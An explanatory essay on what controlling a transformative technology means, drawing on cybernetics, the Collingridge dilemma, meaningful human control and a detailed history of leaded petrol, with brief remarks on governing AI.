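# What it means to control a transformative technology, and what the public and policymakers need to know to do it

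## What it is to control a technology

To control a technology is to decide what it should bring about and to be able to make that happen. The question of control is most urgent for transformative technologies, which can change society on the scale of electricity, nuclear energy or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and political scientists use the word "control" in different senses, but many of them worry that voters and legislators know too little about such technologies to control them. Whether they are right depends on what control requires and who needs to have the relevant knowledge.

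People who call for control of a technology may want a device to do what its user wants. They may want someone to steer how the technology develops and who uses it for what. Or they may want society to get some outcome, such as clean air, and care about devices and steering only as means to it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers began putting into refrigerators in the 1930s and into spray cans in the following decade, show that people can have one of these without the others. A refrigerator filled with CFCs cooled food as its owner wished, but no public body was steering the technology, and the gas was drifting up to the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. Van Zwanenberg, in *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy?*, lists the damage among the major problems with technology that nobody expected. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosol cans, which steered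 the technology regardless of whether any given can sprayed properly. But manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. People can also get the outcome they want without steering or working devices. In 1935 the ozone layer was intact although nobody was protecting it, and a refrigerator that leaked its coolant stopped cooling properly but did the stratosphere no measurable harm.

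### Setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. This definition leaves out luck, as a good one should: few people would call the intact ozone layer of 1935 an achievement. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise, though it can count on it. An honest lottery player does not control winning, which is possible but not reliable, and nobody controls travel faster than light, which is impossible.

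The definition shifts attention from the device to what people are trying to get. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a fine harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. They point out that most writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. In their broader sense, society can lose control even while every machine stays under someone's command. For example, if litigants flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, the courts become worse at deciding cases.

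On this account, control requires four things. One is the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. A job applicant whose applications are all rejected can apply for other work or retire early. Someone who can only send the same application again has lost part of their control, even if nothing prevents them from acting.

Controlling a technology also involves a working control loop, the repeated cycle of observing a situation, deciding what to do, and acting on it. A thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on, and then measures again to check the effect. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and generals and managers have their own versions of it. The cycle has to repeat because the surroundings keep changing. Any part of it can fail.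 The sensor may be biased or slow, the decision-maker may fail to decide, or the action may come too late.

The loop also needs what cyberneticians call requisite variety: at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. A powerful heater that its owner has set never to run at full power has only the variety of a weaker one, and an agency that never dares to use a legal power is in much the same position.

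The remaining requirement is goal alignment, because most controllers work through others who have goals of their own. A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers, but sets routes and pays bonuses so that they deliver the parcels while pursuing their own goals. Those goals have to fit the company's only where they affect the work, so it makes no difference to the company if a driver spends the evenings learning the guitar. But every rule that keeps drivers in line also removes responses they might need when something goes wrong. Chin and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which a manager who wants good solutions from skilled staff may have to give up control over how they work.

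Control is therefore always relative to who holds it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes, but not each sheep. A delivery company controls arrivals, the driver controls the truck, and one can lose control while the other keeps it. In 1970 the makers of CFCs could set sales targets and meet them, while a public that wanted protection from ultraviolet light had no way to secure it. So we can't say whether a technology is "under control" without naming the controller and the goal.

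Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "attainable" and "reliably" in their definition depend on context, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a government is in control. The definition also doesn't require the goal to be good, so a tyrant can be in control. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that having control over others is often bad.

### How knowledge limits control

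Knowledge enters the loop in observing and in deciding. How much control a given amount of knowledge allows can be calculated, at least in a simple setting. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) does this for a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row. The responder sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the responder always does the same thing, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

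Under that assumption a table with *r* rows and *c* columns leaves at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. To keep getting the same outcome as the rows change, the responder must move to a fresh column each time. When the columns run out, a new outcome has to come in. The same result holds for entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂ *n* for *n* equally likely possibilities:

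H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

Eight equally likely disturbances carry 3 bits of uncertainty, and two responses can remove at most 1 bit. At least 2 bits therefore remain in the outcomes, which requires at least four different outcomes. The responder can reach that minimum in the following table.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
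| Outcome of response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome of response B | b | a | d | c | f | e | h | g |

When the responder meets odd-numbered disturbances with A and even-numbered ones with B, the only possible outcomes are a, c, e and g, each occurring a quarter of the time. If only a is acceptable, the responder fails three times in four. It would need at least eight responses to get a every time.

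So far the responder has seen every disturbance coming. Ashby's fuller version of the law covers the case where it does not:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) + H(responses, given the disturbance) − H(responses)

The added term measures how unpredictable the response remains to someone who already knows the disturbance. It is zero when the disturbance determines the response, as in the odd-and-even rule. If the responder is instead blind and tosses a coin between A and B, the added term becomes 1 bit. This cancels the 1 bit that the responses contributed, so all eight outcomes are possible again and equally likely. Having two responses then reduces the outcomes no further than having one. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd later proved a related limit for physical systems. Each bit of information that a controller gathers before it acts lets it remove at most one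 more bit of disorder than a controller that acts blindly, like a heater on a timer, could.

The table also shows that useful knowledge can be much less than full knowledge. The responder needs to know only whether the disturbance is odd or even, not which of the eight has occurred. That is one bit, and with only two responses the other two bits would not help. Similarly, a longer scientific briefing is of little use to a minister who can only permit or forbid a product, unless it could change that choice or the minister gains more options. But somebody had to work out the table to know that odd or even was what mattered.

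In practice, controllers may not have the table. Van Zwanenberg, following the policy scholar Andy Stirling, separates four conditions that people often lump together as uncertainty. Under *risk*, a regulator can list the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each is. Under *uncertainty* in the strict sense, the regulator has the list but not the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, the list is incomplete, as it was for CFCs until chemists worked out in 1974 what chlorine does to ozone. *Ambiguity* is disagreement about which outcomes matter or how to define them, and more measurement will not settle it. Ashby's calculation applies most directly to risk.

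Ashby's law also sets only a lower limit on the number of outcomes, and that limit falls if the surroundings absorb some disturbances by themselves, because outcomes then repeat within a column. When each outcome appears twice in its column, the eight disturbances and two responses can leave as few as two outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference article, gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements and yet copes with a complicated environment. Similarly, a crude thermostat can be enough for a well-insulated house. The equivalent for a technology would be to build in enough margin that many faults end harmlessly without anyone having to diagnose them in time.

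Ashby applied the law to politics. He argued that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted to only one man-power when measured as the power to counter disturbances, though he added that this claim remained to be tested. Any ruler or committee is similarly limited in how much it can notice and respond to. A government can overcome this limit only by employing many people who can observe and respond on their own, and it then has to keep their goals aligned with its own.

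### Whether a controller must understand what it controls

The need to know the table suggests a stronger claim, that nobody can control a thing without a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They used "regulator" to mean anything that counters disturbances. In their example, the regulator is an airport control tower and the system is the aircraft, with their positions and fuel. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator maps each state of the system to a single response.

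To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. If it more often chose the response whose outcome is more common overall, outcomes would be more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses that occur in a given state lead to the same outcome, so all but one are unnecessary. Removing them leaves a rule with one response per state.

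This proves less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that regulators that are not models may do equally well, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper Wentworth has seen. Wentworth also points out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, and that it counts as a "model" any regulator whose response depends only on that state, even one that merely copies its input to its output. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a control tower's outcomes would be perfectly predictable if every flight crashed.

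*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reworks the result, replacing the demand for minimal entropy with the requirement that the agent and its environment stay within some acceptable set of states. It proves that an observer can interpret any agent that manages this as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors give new readings. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend as much on how the observer describes the agent as on the agent itself. The paper uses this to explain how many simple artificial creatures do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

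Wentworth instead looks for conditions under which a regulator must have a real model of the system. The regulator must decide optimally, receive information in stages, and have reason to store as little of it as possible. Most importantly, the later information must determine which problem the regulator faces, out of so many that any difference in its picture of the system would matter to at least one. It must then store at least the whole probability distribution over the system's states. A ministry preparing for a technology whose problems it cannot foresee is in a roughly similar position, although no ministry decides optimally. A ministry that faces a single recurring decision needs to store far less information.

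So when Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of what it is trying to influence, they are relying more on the paper's title than on its proof. The claim is sensible enough as practical advice, but the proof does not show that a legislature must understand a technology as its engineers do.

Conant and Ashby drew another distinction, more important for policy, between regulating by error and regulating by cause. A cow's body does both. A centre in its brain generates heat once the blood has cooled, which is regulation by error. Nerves in its skin sense cold air, so the body can start warming itself before the blood cools, which is regulation by cause. Regulation by error can never be perfect, because it needs an error to respond to. A society that waits for injuries before it acts is regulating by error. It also faces the Collingridge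 dilemma, because the technology may be hard to change by the time the harm shows.

### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons raised the different question of who must answer for what a machine does. In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control" over such weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) defined it by two conditions adapted from philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility.

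The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a weapon whose commanders have reason to spare civilians must behave differently when civilians enter the target area. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. They must also be able to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

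Placing someone beside an off switch does not meet these conditions if that person cannot tell what the machine is doing. But the conditions can be met without anyone operating the machine at the moment it acts. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that switch between a human driver and an automated system such as Tesla's Autopilot. Traffic psychologists had usually thought of control in terms of driving tasks, from planning the route to holding the lane. Under the tracking condition, control also depends on whose reasons the car's behaviour responds to, and a driver having both hands on the wheel is not enough to establish that.

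Tracking is close to goal alignment. Tracing adds something that setting and getting goals leaves out, because whether anyone is answerable for a system doesn't depend on whether it fails badly or delivers what everyone wanted. Tracing also requires at least one person in the chain, though not every voter, to understand the system. Even that can be hard to satisfy in a large project, where an engineer may know what the software can do and an officer may know the place where it will operate, but neither may know both.

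### The view that technology cannot be controlled

Some writers think that human control of technology is an illusion. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that technology had become autonomous. He used the word "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from assembly lines to propaganda. In his view, efficiency settles which method people use, leaving them nothing to decide, and each technique creates problems that call for further techniques. The American political theorist Langdon Winner made a less fatalistic version of the argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that large technical systems drift as consequences that nobody chose pile up. People then start to adjust their ends to the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation.

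The later history of CFCs is evidence against the strong version. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of a cheap and efficient chemical, and over the following decades they almost ended it. Ellul could fairly answer that industry replaced one technique with another and that nobody gave up refrigeration. The case shows that governments steered the choice of substance, but not that they could decide whether to have the technology. Van Zwanenberg adds that the belief in inevitability is politically useful. Official bodies often present technological change as the natural result of scientific progress, with only the safety of each product left to assess. Questions about whether society wants the technology, or would prefer a different one, then never reach the agenda.

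Winner's version is harder to dismiss, and it fits within the framework of Chin and colleagues. A society that adjusts its goals to whatever its machines can deliver has lost the ability to set goals, even if it reliably achieves the ones it ends up with. We can investigate whether this has happened with a particular technology, but the nature of technology does not make it inevitable.

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec raise a more recent objection in a 2025 paper, which Chin and colleagues quote and answer. The paper builds on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described politics, law, science and the economy as systems that each reproduce themselves by their own rules, with no control centre above them. On that view, an outsider can "perturb" such a system but not command it, and the system's own workings determine what happens next. Watson and Brezovec call control a collapsing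 fantasy and recommend replacing it with "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it.

Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks very much like indirect control. They grant that nobody has absolute control over anything. But watching a system, changing its incentives and watching again is a control loop, and it is how the delivery company manages its drivers. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "control", but the two sides also disagree about how predictable social systems are. Indirect influence is control only if it works reliably, which requires someone to predict roughly how the system will respond. If social systems are as unpredictable as Watson and Brezovec believe, attunement will often fail too.

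*From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) takes a position between the two. It argues that nobody can control economies and societies as a driver controls a car, because they are complex systems in which effects are out of proportion to their causes. They resist most pushes, then change abruptly near a tipping point. The paper proposes guiding how such systems organise themselves instead. For example, driver-assistance devices that slightly change how cars react to one another can steady traffic and prevent some jams without anyone directing the individual cars. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a road authority that reliably reduced congestion this way would control congestion, even though it had almost no control over any single car.

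### Supplying the parts of the loop

In a large society, no single body does all the observing, deciding and acting that control requires. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore treat control over AI as the combined capacity of companies, states and technical safeguards to work out what AI systems can do, monitor them, limit them and stop them when necessary. They warn that the gap will widen if AI's capabilities grow faster than this capacity, and acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure.

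Throughout the history of technology, people have added to the capacity for control in three ways: regulation, monitoring and public engagement. Regulation, in the legal sense, means binding rules that a public authority sets and backs with penalties. It gives the control loop the power to act. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about what a technology or its developers are doing. It provides the loop's observations and shows whether earlier actions worked. Public engagement is any organised way of involving people who are neither experts nor officials in a decision. It mainly affects which goals are set, though people have long disagreed about how far experts should defer to it.

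## Leaded petrol and the claim that knowledge comes too late

Societies tend to regulate and monitor a technology only after someone has shown a reason to. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of Aston University, argued that by then it is often too late. To prevent a technology's harms, someone must know that it does or will do harm while it can still be changed. The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that this seldom happens. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

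*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air or to social life. By the time the harms were plain, the car was hard to change. Later writers divide the dilemma into an information problem, that harms are hard to predict early, and a power problem, that the technology is hard to change later. The power problem comes from entrenchment, the build-up of investment, habits and interests around a technology. Collingridge stressed that technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

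Collingridge thought that better forecasting would fail to solve this problem. The standard method, Bayesian decision theory, weights each possible outcome of an option by its probability and picks the option with the best average result. That works under risk, when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, but Collingridge thought that people choosing a new technology decide under ignorance, without a full list of outcomes. He also followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a belief right and can only look for errors in it. So he looked for the choice that would be easiest to correct if it turned out to be wrong, instead of the one most likely to be right.

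### What makes a decision correctable

Collingridge defines a decision as easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. A planner can therefore compare decisions by the cost of monitoring, the time it takes to notice a mistake and respond, the damage done while the mistake lasts, and the cost of applying the remedy, which Collingridge calls the control cost.

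Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* sets out several rules that follow from this. One is to choose options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance, because abandoning them wastes less. Others are to keep more than one technology in use and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. For example, an electricity company could build one huge power station over ten years or ten small ones over two years each. If demand fails to grow, a company building small stations can stop after the third, while a company building the huge one is left with a half-built station. Collingridge looked for four warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

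Some mistakes are hard to notice because a technology can create the conditions that seem to justify it. Collingridge called one such pattern the hedging circle. Energy planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they build for a high forecast of demand. Consumers then use more because energy is plentiful, so the forecast comes true and the planners never find out that they could have built less.

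Small, flexible systems are easier to correct, but they often give up economies of scale. Croy objects that nobody can work out in advance how much correctability is worth paying for. In 1908 people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to monitor the effect of cars on the air, so they could not have estimated what such monitoring would cost. Collingridge's answer was that a planner can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. The planner can then tell which of two options is easier to correct, but not whether the difference is worth paying for, so Croy is right on that point. Deciding that requires some forecast of how bad the mistakes might be, though a rough one may be enough, and complete ignorance is rare. Croy notes that people could foresee the effects of electric cars in 1990 far better than anyone could foresee those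 of cars in 1908. Croy's advice, which is more modest than Collingridge's, is to make sure that at least some options are correctable when developing several.

### Lead enters petrol

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less neatly than the dates suggest. Companies introduced it in the 1920s, and by the time the evidence against it became overwhelming in the 1970s, most cars ran on it. Collingridge knew the case well, and supervised McEvoy (1979), an Aston thesis on choosing a policy for lead in petrol.

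Engineers at General Motors (GM) were looking for a way to prevent knock, in which fuel ignites too early in the cylinder and the engine loses power. In December 1921, a team led by Thomas Midgley found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol worked. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that the team had found a technically better additive, but a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead was enough to treat a gallon. Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year. Sales began in February 1923. The next year, GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee), a chapter for the European Environment Agency, reports that the companies deliberately kept the word "lead" out of the name.

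Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and warnings about its use in petrol came before the first sale. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and endanger public health. The Service's Surgeon General asked the companies whether they had considered this. Midgley replied that they had given it serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

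GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes, under a contract that let the Ethyl Corporation criticise and approve drafts before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had turned down an offer from GM to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

The first clear victims were the workers who made the additive. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's refinery at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within days. Workers had also died at GM and DuPont sites. So many workers at one DuPont plant saw imaginary insects that they called it the "house of butterflies". Needleman and Gee put the deaths at about a dozen, while Kovarik counts at least nineteen. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The companies blamed careless workers, and Midgley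 poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters to show that it was harmless. The Bureau of Mines published its animal study the same week and called the danger to the public remote. Critics replied that the study had used too few animals for too short a time, in cages too well ventilated for lead dust to collect.

### The conference of 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington for one day. In the morning, the industry's speakers argued that motor fuel was essential to progress, that all innovation carries risk, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an apparent "gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

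In the afternoon, the public health scientists argued that the companies should have to prove leaded petrol safe. A doctor named Touart, who had treated many of the workers, wanted it off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that a factory owner can control conditions in a factory, but nobody can control them across a whole country. Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. He was describing the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did, but Henderson thought he already knew enough to act.

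Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, replied that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings by then, but had not. A week earlier he had privately agreed with a colleague that lead had no business in the human body, but added that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

The conference did not discuss alternatives, although the Surgeon General had planned to spend two or three days on them. Kovarik shows that the companies knew of several. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol, and according to a government report that month, about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used it. In 1921 Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30 per cent alcohol blend and praised the fuel to fellow engineers. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl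 lead was the only substance known to science that would prevent knock. The best argument for his position is cost. He had estimated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, though Ford told a member of the government's committee that year that producers could reportedly make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents.

Ethyl suspended sales while that committee, made up of medical experts, investigated. In seven months it studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. It had no measurements of lead in ordinary streets, so one member, Reid Hunt, estimated the public's exposure from a test in Ethyl's laboratory, which implied that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. His very tentative figure was 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained at least 65 times as much, though traffic had grown enormously.

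The committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban at present, provided that proper regulations governed the sale and use of leaded petrol. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might lead to chronic disease, and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Yet the Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies the committee wanted. It recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which Ethyl accepted, but there were no binding regulations. Committee member C. E. A. Winslow had recommended a continuing search for safer additives, but the final report left this out.

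### Research in the industry's hands

For the next forty years, the industry or people it paid did almost all the research on leaded petrol. The main figure was Robert Kehoe, medical director of Ethyl and director of a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the companies had founded with $130,000. Kehoe taught that people naturally absorb lead, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it does no harm below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold.

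Critics at the 1925 conference spotted a flaw in the evidence for this. Kehoe had compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and took this as a sign that lead was normal. But the second group was breathing the plant's air too, and comparing two exposed groups can't reveal harm they share. Kehoe later looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers, their food and their utensils, and concluded that it was natural. His threshold for children was 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), the level at which a doctor could see symptoms, so it excluded any harm too slight for a doctor to notice.

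Meanwhile the product became entrenched. By the mid-1930s lead was in at least 70 per cent of American petrol, and Ethyl barred dealers who cut prices or sold alcohol blends from wholesaling its additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered a competitor to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. He was measuring lead in rocks to find the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, which he and his colleagues later used to study Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. They estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as people did before industry. In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels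 with natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper and called Patterson woefully ignorant, but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified to Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that nobody had shown a danger to public health. Patterson said that people put millions of tonnes of lead into the environment each year, against about 10,000 from natural sources. He also said that health agencies were violating their duties when they relied on the industry to assess its own product. By then Patterson had lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute.

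In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a co-author of the European Environment Agency chapter, studied lead exposure in children. Blood tests mostly show recent exposure, so he measured lead in milk teeth, which store it for years. He collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared their lead content with the children's test scores and behaviour. Children with more lead did worse, even after he allowed for family background and other factors. Sutton, in a history for *Chemistry World*, puts the gap at four IQ points, and Needleman and Gee put it at five.

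The industry called this small, but lowering every child's IQ by five points would raise the share scoring below 70 from about 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cut the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent. These figures assume that scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. A scientist working with the lead industry later accused Needleman of manipulating data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a separate federal inquiry both cleared him, and studies in other countries found the same pattern.

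### The phase-down

Catalytic converters, not Needleman's study, started the removal of lead from American petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. GM planned to use catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it now had a commercial interest in unleaded petrol.

EPA medical staff wanted a separate rule to protect health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. In 1973, when a gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead on average, the agency ordered refiners to reduce the average to 1.7 grams in 1975 and to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a panel of judges struck the rule down as arbitrary. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision. It held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that the EPA could regulate without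 proof of actual harm, which settled the 1925 argument over the burden of proof in favour of the public health scientists.

The schedule slipped, but the limit fell to 0.1 grams in 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The average blood lead of American children under six fell by 78 per cent, from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The timing suggests that cutting lead in petrol was a large cause. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead going into petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. It was not the only cause, since children also took in lead from paint, water pipes and the solder in food cans. Meanwhile US health authorities had lowered the level they counted as poisoning in children to 10 µg/dL, so the average child of the mid-1970s would have counted as poisoned.

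The Campaign for Lead-free Air, founded in Britain in 1981, brought together mothers' groups, trade unions and five political parties, and nine in ten people supported it in polls. The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

### Whether knowledge came too late

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The history of leaded petrol supports the assumption about power. Ethyl's investment and market position made lead much harder to remove in 1973 than in 1925, when the refinery at Bayway was shut and sales had stopped. Even so, once a powerful company wanted lead gone and a court had upheld the regulator, refiners removed about 95 per cent of it within thirteen years of the 1973 rule.

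Collingridge's assumption about knowledge holds up less well. He held that early on, people cannot know enough about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". How much knowledge warrants control depends on who has to prove what. By Touart's standard, the scientists of 1925 knew enough to keep lead off the market, and by Howard's they did not. Nobody had yet shown that small doses lower children's intelligence, which would have been hard to do in 1925. But people could have measured lead in the streets and followed exposed workers for years, as the government's committee asked. The knowledge came late partly because the only organisations paying for research did not want to find it.

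Collingridge called the tendency of a few experts to dominate a field the "Kehoe problem", as Genus and Stirling note. A society can also lose knowledge it once had. Kovarik reports that when Ethyl and the EPA went to court in 1974, none of the lawyers had heard of the 1920s controversy. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called it the first such ordinance, although the paper had covered earlier bans.

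Collingridge's remedy would still have helped. A fuel additive looks easy to correct, since refineries can stop adding it and alcohol blends needed no new kind of car, but lead fails his other tests. It poisons people slowly and without obvious symptoms, so mistakes take decades to discover, and it stays in soil long after sales stop. A regulator in 1925 could have seen both problems from what doctors already knew about lead, without predicting anything about IQ.

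### Parson's reply

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks the dilemma is real but stronger in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson 2016) separates knowledge conditions (how well people understand a risk and what would reduce it) from control conditions (the technical, administrative, legal and political means to act). Where one is weak, the other can sometimes make up for it. Looking back over about forty years, Parson finds three kinds of risk that societies handled fairly well and three that gave them more trouble.

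| Kind of risk | Knowledge conditions | Control conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Handled fairly well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Good | Good enough, though often late | Known pollutants from cars and factories |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Weak for rare disasters | Strong | Nuclear power stations, civil aviation |
| Research that might cause a catastrophe | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders |
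| *Harder to handle* | | | |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Weak and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, acid rain, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak, because control means policing behaviour | Smartphones, climate engineering, genetic enhancement of children |
| Loosely defined technology | Very weak | Weak, because rules miss their target | Genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, AI |

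Familiar harms are manageable because new machines still burn known fuels and give off known substances. Parson says campaigners for control often lose at first, but win more easily as the pollution grows and engineers find ways to reduce it. With nuclear power, regulators cannot calculate the chance of a rare accident well, so they demand several layers of protection, and few people oppose strict control in principle. Parson compares the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that a UN-backed study projected from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with an estimated 13,200 deaths a year from US coal-fired power stations in 2010. Estimates of the Chernobyl toll vary widely, and a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. Parson also says that nuclear waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons still lack comparable precautions. Completed research that might have caused a catastrophe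 did not cause one, but Parson allows that humanity may have been lucky.

Parson does not discuss leaded petrol, which is hard to place in the table. Everyone knew that lead was poisonous, which suggests a familiar harm in a new product. But Parson's newly discovered harms include those from substances that people knew to be dangerous in large amounts and thought harmless in small ones. Lead fit that description for anyone who believed Kehoe. So a risk's place in the table can depend on whose evidence people accept, and companies have an interest in changing it.

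AI is classed as a loosely defined technology because the name covers many activities with different risks. People argue about "AI" as if it were one thing, and a law aimed at it can restrict harmless uses, miss dangerous ones, or become outdated after small changes in the technology. Parson's example is laws against cloning and stem-cell research, which researchers easily got around. Parson expected AI, among other fields, to produce more of the hard cases, because its effects would depend heavily on how people chose to use it.

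### Early control and who exercises it

Parson's proposals are for governments that must act on weak knowledge. Parson argues that risk assessors should take disciplined speculation seriously, including about how people might want to use a new capability, instead of waiting for results that meet the usual scientific standard. Governments should also be readier to act before they know exactly which controls they want, which might include restricting some research. For example, Parson mentions gene-editing kits that cost about $200 in 2016. Once thousands of hobbyists own such kits, a government can do little to control how they are used. Because early controls will often be wrong, officials need the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. Parson would therefore delegate more authority to technically competent bodies, including some power to decide which technologies and uses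 the rules cover, which legislators usually decide.

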